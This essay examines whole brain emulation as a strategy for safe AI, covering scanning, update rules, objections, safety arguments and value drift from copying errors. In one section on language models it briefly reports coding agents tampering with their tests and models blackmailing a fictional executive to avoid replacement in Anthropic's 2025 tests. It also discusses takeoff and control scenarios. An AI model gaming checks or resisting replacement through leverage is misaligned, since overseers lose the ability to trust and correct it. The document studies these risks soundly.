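# Brain emulation as a strategy for safe transformative AI

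## What brain emulation is and how it became a proposal for AI safety

Whole brain emulation is the proposed technique of copying a particular person's brain into software. Technicians would record the brain's structure in fine detail, programmers would build a model from the data, and a computer would run the model, which should then think and behave as that person would. The running program is called an *emulation* (also an "upload" or "em"), and the person whose brain was copied is its *original*. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse brain.

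Computational neuroscientists are interested in brain emulation because it is the logical end point of their models, and some people hope it will let them outlive their bodies. Researchers who worry about advanced AI are interested because a copy of a decent person would start out with human motives. If the first machine intelligence at or above human level were such a copy, nobody would have to work out how to put those motives into a machine.

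*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) distinguishes emulation from two other routes to human-level AI. On the *de novo* route, programmers devise the algorithms without copying a particular brain. Today's language models are de novo AI in this sense, even though they learn from human writing. *Neuromorphic AI* borrows working principles from the brain, so it resembles human brains in some respects, while an emulation copies a specific person. Neuromorphic AI and emulation draw on much of the same neuroscience, but Eth expects neuromorphic AI to need more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, and emulation to need more knowledge of its details. A model of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between the two.

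Copying a mind may not require understanding it. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the task to porting a program to a new computer. A programmer who knows the program's language can port it line by line without knowing what the program is for.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, make the idea more exact by separating an emulation from a simulation. Describe a brain as a system with a state $x$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O$, where

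$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A second system simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain if its states can be matched one to one with the brain's and, under that matching, also change according to $f$. Emulation is the stricter standard, because a simulation can reach the right outputs through a different internal process. Strictly speaking, no copy of a brain would pass even the test for simulation, because as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, which makes small initial differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, on which the model's errors are smaller than the noise already in the brain, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

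This distinction matters for safety because a program that runs on the person's internal dynamics should act as the person would even in situations nobody tested, whereas a program that has only learned to give the person's usual answers might do anything in them.

### What an emulation needs

*Scanning* records the structure and state of one brain: which neurons connect to which, through which synapses (the junctions between them), and how strongly. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a sceptical memo, a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and a microscope has to resolve details of roughly 15 nanometres to tell the synapses apart. Current methods destroy the brain. Technicians chemically fix the tissue, slice it, sometimes swell it with a gel, and image it piece by piece. Software then has to trace every fibre through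 the images and build a database of cells and connections.

*Functionalization* is working out the rules by which neurons compute and change, so that a brain scan can run as an emulation. The memo sorts these rules by timescale. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds, and biophysicists have understood the equations for this fairly well for decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly over fractions of a second to seconds. Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours, and the brain grows new synapses and prunes old ones over days to weeks. Slower changes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood. The rules that govern learning and lasting change are called the *update rules*.

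Most demonstrations so far leave out the update rules. They hold the strengths of the synapses fixed, which the memo calls a frozen-weights approximation, so the result can't learn or form new memories. The memo predicts that such a model of a person would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer. Even the field's own definitions can omit learning. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires a minimal brain emulation to cover nearly all neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level wiring diagram, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that learning does not seem to be among these requirements. A human model could meet them without being able to learn, and it would then be useless as a safe AI because it could not take in the problem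 people wanted it to work on.

A complete wiring diagram of a brain (a *connectome*) is not enough to run an emulation, because it shows how cells connect but not what each cell does with the signals that reach it. Electron microscopes show the shapes of synapses but can't distinguish between different receptor proteins, which help determine a signal's effect. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations, phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags on proteins) and receptor densities as parts of the brain's state.

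The standard cautionary example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, simulations of the worm can reproduce basic movements, but the most advanced of them, BAAIWorm, can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. One reason is that there are too few recordings of neural activity to infer and test the rules that govern it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution, and have not yet recorded any animal's whole brain at that resolution.

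In the fruit fly, however, models based on the connectome have correctly predicted how neurons respond and what certain circuits do in feeding and grooming. This suggests that wiring, combined with fairly simple assumptions about neurons, can explain a surprising amount about some circuits. These models are still far from reproducing a whole animal with its memories.

An emulation also needs hardware and some kind of body. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs roughly 10 billion billion calculations a second and one to three petabytes of memory, and say that memory and the links between chips are now the main limits on such models. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that quite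 crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for it to find life worth living and do useful work, such as mathematics or writing novels.

### The assumption that everything rests on

The strategy assumes that reproducing the functional organisation of a brain also reproduces the person's behaviour. The argument is that behaviour comes from the state of the brain, its inputs, and the rules by which the state changes, and that differences below some level of detail don't affect behaviour. A copy of the state and the rules at that level would therefore respond as the original would. Motives and moral dispositions help produce behaviour, so the copy would have them too. The safety case depends on this last step, called *value inheritance*.

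The case for emulation depends mostly on the claim about levels of detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An emulator of an old computer does not have to model the electric currents in the chips, because the logic operations come out the same whatever the currents do in detail. In a turbulent fluid, however, nobody can predict the large eddies without the small ones. Emulation is possible in principle if the brain is like the chip, and infeasible if it is like the fluid. Hanson argued in 1994 that brain states are stable against small disturbances, which would make the brain like the chip. That seems right, since people remain themselves through fevers and after drinking coffee, but it does not establish how much detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants placed the necessary level somewhere between networks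 of firing neurons and a model that also tracks neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two thought that cruder models might do, and two thought that emulation might need the states and locations of protein complexes, at least at first. There is still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means, according to one of the researchers whom MIT's McGovern Institute quotes on digital brains.

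The safety argument depends on what an emulation does, so it does not require a settled view of consciousness or personal identity. The roadmap sets out success criteria in ascending levels. Near the bottom are a parts list and a complete scan. Higher up is an "individual brain emulation", whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other. At the top are an emulation that can fill a human social role, one that has real subjective experience, and one that counts as the same person continuing to live. Someone who wants to survive as an upload needs the last of these, while a trustworthy machine intelligence requires an individual emulation that behaves as its original would and for the same motives, over long periods and in unfamiliar situations. Whether the emulation feels anything still matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it.

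However, the roadmap's wording for an individual emulation is too loose for this purpose. A copy could keep most of the original person's memories and skills, and resemble that person more than anyone else, but still have lost some of their compassion.

### Two philosophical objections

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a connectome is enough to reproduce a mind, because it leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other neuromodulators. These chemicals can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm, and drugs that act on them alter a person's mood and motivation without rewiring the brain. He concludes that defenders of emulation face an unpleasant choice. They can hold that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, in which case a copy needs far more data than they had hoped. Or they can accept what he calls the biological theory, on which consciousness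 depends on the brain's particular biological machinery and no functional copy would be conscious. Mandelbaum considers the biological theory still a live option but does not claim that it is true.

The chemical evidence is a strong objection to copying a brain from its wiring alone. It is a weaker objection to the roadmap, whose more detailed candidate levels already include ion channels and neurotransmitter concentrations. For the roadmap, the evidence means that an emulation would be harder to build, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

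Mandelbaum also suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. An upload without feelings might therefore have no desires, and then it would do nothing, or at least nobody would know how to motivate it. If he is right, the safety argument can't set consciousness aside as easily as the previous paragraphs did. But this worry requires that feelings affect behaviour in ways a functional copy would miss. If they do, the copy would sit idle where its original would have acted, and its makers would see it fail the ordinary behavioural test. Otherwise, the copy would act as the original would, with or without feelings, which was Hanson's answer to this kind of doubt in 1994.

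In a February 2026 talk that Flux published as *The myth of mind uploading* (2026), Jaeger puts the chance that mind uploading will ever happen and help people achieve immortality at basically zero. He objects to the premise that a mind can be separated from its physical substrate, which uploading requires, though he is willing to leave the engineering questions open. He argues that people who accept this premise abstract computational patterns from a continuous tangle of tissue, cells, chemistry and electricity, then mistake those patterns for the mind itself.

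Jaeger's main target is a thought experiment by Hans Moravec and David Chalmers, in which artificial parts replace the neurons of a brain one at a time. He likens it to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced until none of the originals were left. The ship keeps its function because it is a machine, with a finite number of cleanly separable parts, and he thinks the analogy misleads when people apply it to a human being.

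Jaeger mostly argues against people who want to live forever, and much of what he says concerns experience and identity. The part relevant to safety is his doubt about separable parts, which is close to the question of scale separation. He also objects that the computational view of the mind is untestable even in principle. That may be true of its claims about consciousness, but it is less true of its claims about behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if brain activity were not computable, careful emulations would show large discrepancies from real brains, and researchers can look for those in worms and flies. It is unclear how much a good result in a fly would reveal about kindness in a human copy. Mandelbaum disagrees with Jaeger about the body, and thinks that adding senses, movement and objects to interact with would be a small step for anyone who could copy a whole brain.

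### From forecast to strategy

Hanson's 1994 essay was mainly about economics, not safety. He asked what would happen if AI turned out to be so hard that people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds, and his answers were cheap copying, a population explosion and falling wages. The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford, covered what emulation would take technically and left aside social consequences and ethics. It promoted emulation partly on the grounds that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody could say how far away AI was. The roadmap became the field's reference document (Schons, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*).

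Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon began examining emulation as an AI safety question around 2010, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the comparison with other routes to a wider audience. According to Eth, Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was more dangerous than either emulation or de novo AI, and leaned towards developing de novo AI before emulation. Eth argued in his own paper for developing emulation first.

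By then, brain emulation had changed from something people forecast to something they might try to bring about. This kind of effort is called *differential technology development*, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Eth gives several reasons to speed up the protective technology instead of slowing the dangerous one. Far fewer people work on the protective technology, so each extra person makes a larger difference. Strong interests support the dangerous one, and if careful developers hold back, they leave the field to careless ones.

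The difficulty is that research rarely speeds up only one thing. Let $p_E$, $p_N$ and $p_D$ be the chances that emulation, neuromorphic AI or de novo AI comes first, and let $V_E$, $V_N$ and $V_D$ be how well the world can expect to do in each case. The chances add up to one, so a push that shifts them changes the overall prospect by

$$\Delta p_E\,(V_E - V_D) + \Delta p_N\,(V_N - V_D).$$

Eth ranks emulation-first above de novo AI first, and neuromorphic-first last ($V_E > V_D > V_N$). He supports faster work on emulation on condition that it makes emulation-first more likely and neuromorphic-first no more likely. Under that condition, neither change in probability lowers the expected value. Otherwise, the result depends on the sizes of the changes in probability and the differences in value. For example, a programme that adds two percentage points to emulation-first and one to neuromorphic-first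 is worthwhile only if emulation's advantage over de novo AI is more than half as large as neuromorphic AI's disadvantage. This calculation is still too simple because it holds the values fixed, whereas a programme that speeds up every route lowers them by leaving people less time to prepare.

Fast progress in de novo AI then made the strategy more urgent but also less likely to work. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire, because many people now expected human-level AI much sooner and some wondered whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation to match. The organisers named three conditions: human-level AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the speed-up must not create other risks or ethical problems. Rao's *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe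 AI Workshop* (2024) describes a second meeting in Berkeley, which about sixty people attended. Both meetings also covered brain-computer interfaces and "lo-fi" approaches, which try to approximate a brain or a person without a full map. The field was still tiny; Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation.

People outside that circle have been less enthusiastic. 80,000 Hours' career advice page *Whole brain emulation* says that research on governing the technology could be important, but expresses uncertainty about whether accelerating it would be good. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, whose author made many of the estimates with the language model Claude, concludes that human emulation will almost certainly arrive after human-level AI and that the safety case for it is weak anyway.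 *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, by contrast, accepts that a true emulation of a human being would be very helpful, but argues that researchers will learn to copy parts of the brain's intelligence long before they can copy a person, and that developers of other AI will use those parts.

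## Why an emulated person might be safer than an AI built from scratch

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of ways neuroscience could make AI safer, points out that an emulation only has to be safer than the AI people would otherwise build to be worth preferring. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three reasons to expect an emulation to be safer. People would understand its abilities better, because they have long experience of human minds. It would inherit human motives. It would also lead to a slower *takeoff*, the rise of machine intelligence from about the human level to far above it. Salamon and Shulman also argued that developers would find it easier to coordinate, because they could prepare safeguards for a kind of mind they already knew. These arguments have separate premises, and Bostrom found weaknesses in all three of his.

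### Inheriting values instead of specifying them

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that a mind with goals rearranges the world to suit them, and that a more intelligent mind can rearrange it more deeply. Most changes on that scale would kill people. Values differ starkly between animal species, and the range of possible values seems far wider still, so anyone who designs a powerful AI has to give it values from the very small part of that range that is safe for people.

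Eth says the designer must find a way to give a machine any chosen set of values and must also state human values in a form the machine can use. He doubts that anyone could explicitly specify a value such as fairness or happiness.

The second part is hard because a definition of fairness doesn't apply itself. Suppose a man leaves a house to his three children, one of whom gave up a career to nurse him. A fair-minded person can see that the nursing matters, that an old promise about the house might matter too, and that the children's heights don't. Nobody ever gave that person a list. To put this more exactly, suppose an agent ranks each possible outcome $o$ by

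$$V(c(o)),$$

where $c$ describes the outcome in terms of concepts such as harm, consent and fairness, and $V$ weighs those concepts against each other. A developer could write down an excellent $V$ and still get a terrible result if $c$ counted a permanently drugged patient as happy. New technology makes this worse, because it creates outcomes unlike any that people have judged before.

Copying a person's brain would copy their $V$ and $c$ together, the values along with the machinery that interprets them and applies them to new cases. Nobody would have to write down either function or know where the boundary between them lies. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) states this premise most strongly, claiming that the emulation starts out as an exact replica of the original's personality, with the same memories and "internal value system". Eth concludes that a correctly built emulation would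 generally be safe even if nobody had done much work on AI safety, whereas a large safety effort might still fail for de novo AI.

Developers could copy a person's values without separating them from the rest of the brain, but then nobody could check them, and the emulation would get whatever values the original had. The argument therefore requires the original person to have good motives and the copy to preserve them, which copying errors could prevent. Those motives must also keep guiding the emulation's behaviour in a new kind of life.

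People's motives are often bad. Bostrom points out that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that a copy might also inherit aggression and power-seeking. Salamon showed her audience a picture of marching soldiers while telling them that emulations would have human values. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the possibility of a weapon that has human intelligence and needs no rest. Most people who have fought wars of conquest had healthy brains, so copying a brain faithfully does not protect against such behaviour.

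Choosing a decent person to emulate would help, but that person's record of decent conduct comes from ordinary life. Bostrom doubts that anyone could predict how even a virtuous person would act with superhuman intelligence, in radically alien circumstances, and with a chance to take over the world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly warns that an emulated brain might be less moral than the biological one, because its environment and abilities would be so different. This seems like a serious problem. People keep their promises partly because they are honest and partly because others would notice if they didn't, and it's hard to tell from someone's record how much each reason contributed.

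An emulation inherits its values from a human, which limits how strange they can be. Bostrom's examples of AIs with alien goals are machines that value only paperclips or only the digits of pi. Even a selfish person with far too much power would probably want a world that still had people in it. This is a big advantage if the main danger is a machine that doesn't care about people at all. It doesn't protect against malice, which some humans have and a paperclip-making machine would not. Bostrom leaves readers to decide, from their own view of human nature, whether humanlike motives are reassuring.

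### Predicting a familiar kind of mind

Bostrom's argument from experience is mainly about abilities. People know a lot about what human intelligence is good and bad at, but in 2014 they had no experience of human-level AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* extends the argument to behaviour in general. People constantly work out what others believe and want, and they could do this with an emulation. The emulation could also do it with them, so it would probably understand what they meant by a request. The review suggests that when a detailed brain model failed, it might fail in more human ways.

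Eth thinks that screening an emulation for safety would be much easier than screening an AI built from scratch, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to diagnose antisocial tendencies. Salamon points out that testers could also restart an emulation from the same saved state as often as they liked. They could offer it a bribe, restart it, threaten it, and compare the results, without the emulation remembering any earlier test. This would be a big improvement on interviewing a biological person, but not an advantage over language models, which developers can restart in the same way.

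Bostrom's main objection is that knowing what a mind can do now is different from knowing how it will respond to modification. Our centuries of experience are with unmodified human intellects, so we can infer little from them about an intellect altered to perform better. A careful team might design an AI whose responses to change were easier to understand than a brain's. The argument from experience is therefore strongest for an unenhanced emulation and weakens with each alteration.

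Even an unaltered emulation would be unfamiliar in some ways. All of psychologists' evidence comes from people who have bodies, age, can be in only one place, and live at the same speed as everyone else. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that people might be unable to reason about simulations that run much faster than they do. A psychiatrist would have to slow such an emulation down to interview it, and the interview would not show how it behaves at full speed.

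*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which a company called OpenMind creates Emma from brain scans of thousands of high-functioning volunteers, so she is a composite and not an emulation of one person. Emma is intelligent enough to trigger safety rules that require the company to *red-team* her, or try to provoke the behaviour it fears. It secretly places her in virtual situations that set her deepest values against humanity's interests. Her hardware doesn't age, but her performance drops drastically if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset.

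The story shows that a careful developer would have reasons to test a mind made from human brains, though it is invented and can't show how emulations would behave. Experience with biological people would not answer every question. For example, no psychologist has data on what a healthy mind is like after a hundred years of continuous work. Testing an emulation is also ethically worse than testing most software, since deceiving Emma about her whole world may wrong her. Salamon accepted that moral objections might prevent developers from testing emulations and confining them to carefully designed roles. If so, developers would lose some of the checks that make the argument from predictability attractive.

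### Whether a copied brain would improve slowly

Eth expects emulation to lead to a slower takeoff because brains are messy and their architecture limits what they can do. An AI might rewrite its own code, use its increased intelligence to rewrite it again, and quickly become far more capable than any human. An emulation that tried this would have to improve a brain that nobody designed. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that a change in one place causes trouble in another. Eth also points out that the world already contained seven billion human-level minds and none of them had taken over. He thinks people would probably have time to stop an emulation that turned out to be dangerous.

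Bostrom was less sure that the takeoff would be slower, but he suggested two reasons why it might be. First, emulating a brain is an inefficient way to produce intelligence, so any *hardware overhang* (surplus computing power already available when the crucial software arrives) would support fewer emulations than AIs. Second, an AI might use all the available computing power to form one giant intellect, whereas emulations would surpass humanity only in speed and numbers.

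Current estimates support the point about efficiency. The sceptical 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition estimates that running one emulation at human speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Nobody could run emulations in vast numbers if each needed that much hardware. However, the estimate applies to today's hardware. If computers became much cheaper while neuroscientists were still working out the update rules, there would already be a surplus of computing power when the first emulation ran.

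The brain's messiness also addresses only part of the problem. Salamon lists four ways digital minds could bring sudden change: people can copy them, run them on faster hardware, coordinate many copies more easily than a crowd of strangers, and have them improve themselves. A tangled architecture slows only self-improvement. Even that might not be very slow, because experimenters could try many variations on a brain without understanding it, as evolution did, and then copy any successful version to all their hardware.

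*Superintelligence 27*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, also suggests an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress with emulation, so the transition might not be slower than one to AI. One possible reason is that a brain model with a serious fault may be useless as a worker, while a model without the fault can do any job the original could. Fixing the last such fault would then take developers from having almost nothing useful to having a skilled adult they could copy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* adds that cruder simulations might help researchers build better ones, which would speed up the later steps.

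*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary of a Carboncopies Foundation workshop, reports further doubts from two participants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has also founded AI safety organisations, worried about very capable emulations that weren't quite human. If removing part of an emulation's humanity gave it some other advantage, emulation might set off a takeoff in a way that AI would not. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered AI would be a better one. His complaint supports the argument for a slow takeoff, since safety would require a poor starting point for self-improvement. But it also means that people who wanted rapid improvement would have a reason to build something else.

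*NeuroAI for AI Safety* explains Bostrom's third reason differently, saying that emulation requires huge investments in scanning and recording equipment, so people should be able to forecast its arrival and prepare. Bostrom made this point separately from his argument about takeoff. The two claims are distinct, since people could see a technology coming for twenty years and it could still change the world within a month of arriving. The claim about advance notice is more secure, because an unexpected idea can suddenly advance AI, whereas nobody can emulate a brain without first building scanning facilities, image-processing software and detailed models of neurons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also contrasts the measurable milestones of emulation, such as scanning resolution and simulation speed, with the ambiguous benchmarks that forecasters use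 for AI.

### Preparing safeguards before the technology arrives

Salamon and Shulman argue that emulation could make it easier for developers to coordinate on safety. When several developers compete to build powerful AI, each one that stops to work on safety risks losing its lead. The pressure is worst if nobody knows what sort of mind will be built first, because much of the safety work then has to wait until that mind exists, when delay is most damaging. With emulation, people would know in advance that the new minds would be more or less human, so they could do more of the work years earlier, before anyone had a lead to lose.

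Salamon's example of what they might prepare is a modern version of the panopticon, the prison design in which guards can watch every inmate. Managers could test an emulated worker repeatedly, learn how that person reacts, and fit them into a narrow role in a larger system that would behave more predictably than any individual. She herself calls this dystopian. Less oppressive preparations could include laws on who may copy a person and who is responsible for what the copy does, and agreements between governments on how to inspect the computers that run emulations. The visible milestones would help here too, because rivals could agree to adopt a particular rule once scanning reached a particular resolution.

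She also suggests that emulated people might take more care over the future. They would be potentially immortal, and having already lived through one radical technological change, they might take the next one seriously. This is fairly speculative, and someone with a backup copy might just as easily become reckless.

The argument's weakest assumption is that people who are able to prepare will do so. Governments often know about a danger for decades and do little. Emulation could also start its own race, as Bostrom feared, and a developer close to winning would have a reason to drop the agreed safeguards. Legislators could also know how people behave and still not know how to govern people who can be copied, because existing laws assume that each person has one body and casts one vote. Still, the argument requires weaker assumptions than the others do. It depends on the general character of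 emulations being easier to foresee than that of an unknown AI, not on emulations being good or slow to improve.

### Comparing emulations with today's language models

These arguments all compare emulation with AI built from scratch, which has changed a lot since 2014. Bostrom could say then that nobody had experience of human-level AI. In 2017 Eth mentioned that an AI might learn values by observing people and receiving their feedback, but thought the limited supply of data would hold this approach back. Developers have since trained language models on huge amounts of human writing and adjusted them with human ratings. A current model can discuss the dying man's house with some subtlety, including the promise and the nursing.

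The 2026 memo relies on this change when it denies that emulations would clearly be more trustworthy than AI. It argues that language models already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning, that researchers can see much more of what happens inside them than inside a person, and that developers will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them by the time emulation arrives. The memo expresses doubt that humans are as trustworthy as a well-tested AI, and even more doubt that a perfect copy of a human would stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances.

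The point about seeing inside is right for now but may not remain so. An emulation's entire state would also sit in a computer's memory, where researchers could read every simulated neuron, but they lack a way to tell from the neurons what the person intends. Researchers have made some progress on the equivalent problem for language models, and can experiment on those models with fewer ethical worries. But language models are not the understandable AI that Bostrom hoped a careful team might engineer, because training produces their inner workings and researchers have to work out afterwards what those are.

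The best reply to the memo is that imitating human text need not reproduce human motives. In terms of the earlier formula, reading vast amounts of human writing is a good way to learn $c$, the concepts people use to describe what matters, but the model's choices may still not depend on a human $V$. A system can predict what a kind person would write without being kind, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes more generally that a system can learn to imitate people's behaviour through shortcuts that work on familiar cases but fail catastrophically on new ones. An accurate emulation should be less likely to fail this way because it reproduces the original person's internal dynamics.

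The behaviour of language models gives this reply some support. AI coding agents have sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check their programs instead of fixing the programs. In simulated workplaces that the AI developer Anthropic set up in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced.

These models were trained on a huge amount of writing in which people treat cheating and blackmail as wrong, but that training didn't prevent either. The evidence is limited. Anthropic deliberately left the models few options other than blackmail, so the result doesn't show how they behave in ordinary work. People also cheat and blackmail each other, and nobody has an emulation to put through the same tests.

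The same evidence partly supports the memo, because Anthropic found the blackmail by testing. Developers of language models can test the system they plan to release on a huge number of tasks. With the first emulation, most of the evidence would come from the original person's life, which might include forty years of honest dealing outside any test. No language model has a record like that, and it would be a good reason to trust the original. It would be a reason to trust the emulation only if the copy were accurate and the person's honesty did not depend on having a human life.

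## How errors in the copy could change a person's values

The first emulations will almost certainly contain mistakes. Scanners will misread some synapses, and neuroscientists will have to guess some of the rules by which a brain changes. If a mistake stops the emulation from speaking or thinking, its makers will notice and try again. A more dangerous mistake would gradually change what the emulation cares about while leaving its speech, competence and memories intact.

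### What fixed synapses leave out

Errors show up at different times because the brain works on several timescales. If a model got the fast electrical signalling badly wrong, its activity would probably die out or spread like a seizure, and engineers would see this almost at once. If it got the brief changes in synapse strength badly wrong, problems should also appear early, perhaps as trouble following a sentence.

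Errors in the slower processes behind learning could stay hidden for longer, because they might make no visible difference on the first day. These processes depend on gene activity and newly made proteins, and sleep, stress and hormones all influence them.

An emulation with fixed synapses has only the fast processes. Given a long contract to review, it might comment sensibly on the first paragraph but would forget it long before the last page. Its values would have little time to change, but it couldn't do much useful work in that time either, and existing language models would probably be more helpful.

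Damage to the brain's memory system can affect moral judgement. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) tested patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. The patients approved of harming one person for a greater benefit less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed stronger emotional arousal. These patients could still learn in other ways, so they are only a rough guide to an emulation that can't learn at all.

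### Drift from slightly wrong update rules

A useful emulation therefore needs update rules, which are hard to measure. Neuroscientists would like to watch individual synapses in an intact brain for days, but the microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they can take only one picture. Neurons in a dish can be measured repeatedly, but only under artificial conditions. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the broadest recordings of living animals last minutes to hours and often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to follow individual spikes.

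Small errors in the update rules would probably leave an emulation coherent. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is fairly robust. Learning and emotion seem more sensitive to chemistry. Benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, common antidepressants alter emotional responses, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might be recognisably the same person with a different temperament, like someone who has taken a drug for years, or it might reach a state that no biological brain could.

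Errors in the rules are more worrying than random errors in the scan because they don't average out. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses, and the scanner misjudges each one's strength by about 10%, independently of the others. The error in their average strength is only about $10\%/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1\%$. If a wrong rule instead makes all 10,000 synapses 10% too strong, their average strength is also 10% too high, and the same happens in every neuron that uses the rule.

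A toy model shows how such an error could build up. Let $d$ be the distance between the emulation's character and the character the original would have had by then, measured on one trait, such as reluctance to hurt people. The wrong rule pushes the trait by $\varepsilon$ a day, while other processes pull it back in proportion to the distance, at a rate $k$:

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \varepsilon - k\,d, \qquad d(t) = \frac{\varepsilon}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right).$$

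If $k$ is positive, the drift levels off at $\varepsilon/k$. If $k$ is zero, it grows steadily as $\varepsilon t$, and if $k$ is negative, each change makes further change easier. In the table, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and one unit of drift is a change that close friends would notice.

| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift corrects itself ($k = 0.1$) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
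| Nothing corrects it ($k = 0$) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Drift feeds itself ($k = -0.01$) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.7 | beyond any sensible scale |

On the first day, nobody could tell these three emulations apart. Healthy brains presumably have many processes that pull them back towards normal, but those processes also depend on update rules, so a faulty emulation might lack some of those processes.

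### Evidence from brain injury and drugs

Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ or $k$ for an emulation yet, but neurologists have seen many people whose motives changed when their brains changed physically. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six adults whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides by burst aneurysms or the removal of tumours. This region, near the bottom and middle of the frontal lobes, supports social emotions. The researchers compared these patients with 12 people who had brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people, and gave everyone 50 hypothetical scenarios.

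The patients answered normally when the scenario had nothing to do with morality, or when the harm was impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person and away from five. They also rejected every plainly selfish act, such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it. They differed from the other groups in 13 harder cases, in which someone could prevent a greater harm only by personally doing something horrible, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage.

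The result shows that moral judgement can change while intelligence stays generally intact. It doesn't show that the patients had become worse people, because philosophers disagree about the right answer in such cases. Previous research had found that people with this damage still know the usual social and moral rules. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on those rules because they lacked the normal emotional reaction to harming someone. The patients answered like everyone else unless the rules conflicted, in which case they gave more weight to the number of lives saved. An emulation with a similar fault could pass an intelligence test and an ethics exam and still be unusually willing to sacrifice people for what it took to be the greater good.

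Other studies have found the same pattern. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion research, adds that these patients tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they judge failed attempts at harm abnormally. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this region before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. An emulation of an adult would start with values the original had already learned, so patients injured as adults are the closer comparison. But the childhood cases suggest that a fault in this region could also impair any moral learning the emulation still had to do.

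Drugs can shift moral judgement without destroying any tissue. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers three treatments on separate occasions: citalopram, an antidepressant that strengthens the effect of serotonin; atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical; and a placebo. There were 24 volunteers, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which treatment they had taken. On citalopram, volunteers were more likely to judge harmful acts forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. Siegel and Crockett (2013) explain in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that nearly all of this effect came from people who scored high on empathy. The same chemical change can therefore affect two people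 differently, and an error that was harmless in one emulation might do a lot of harm in another.

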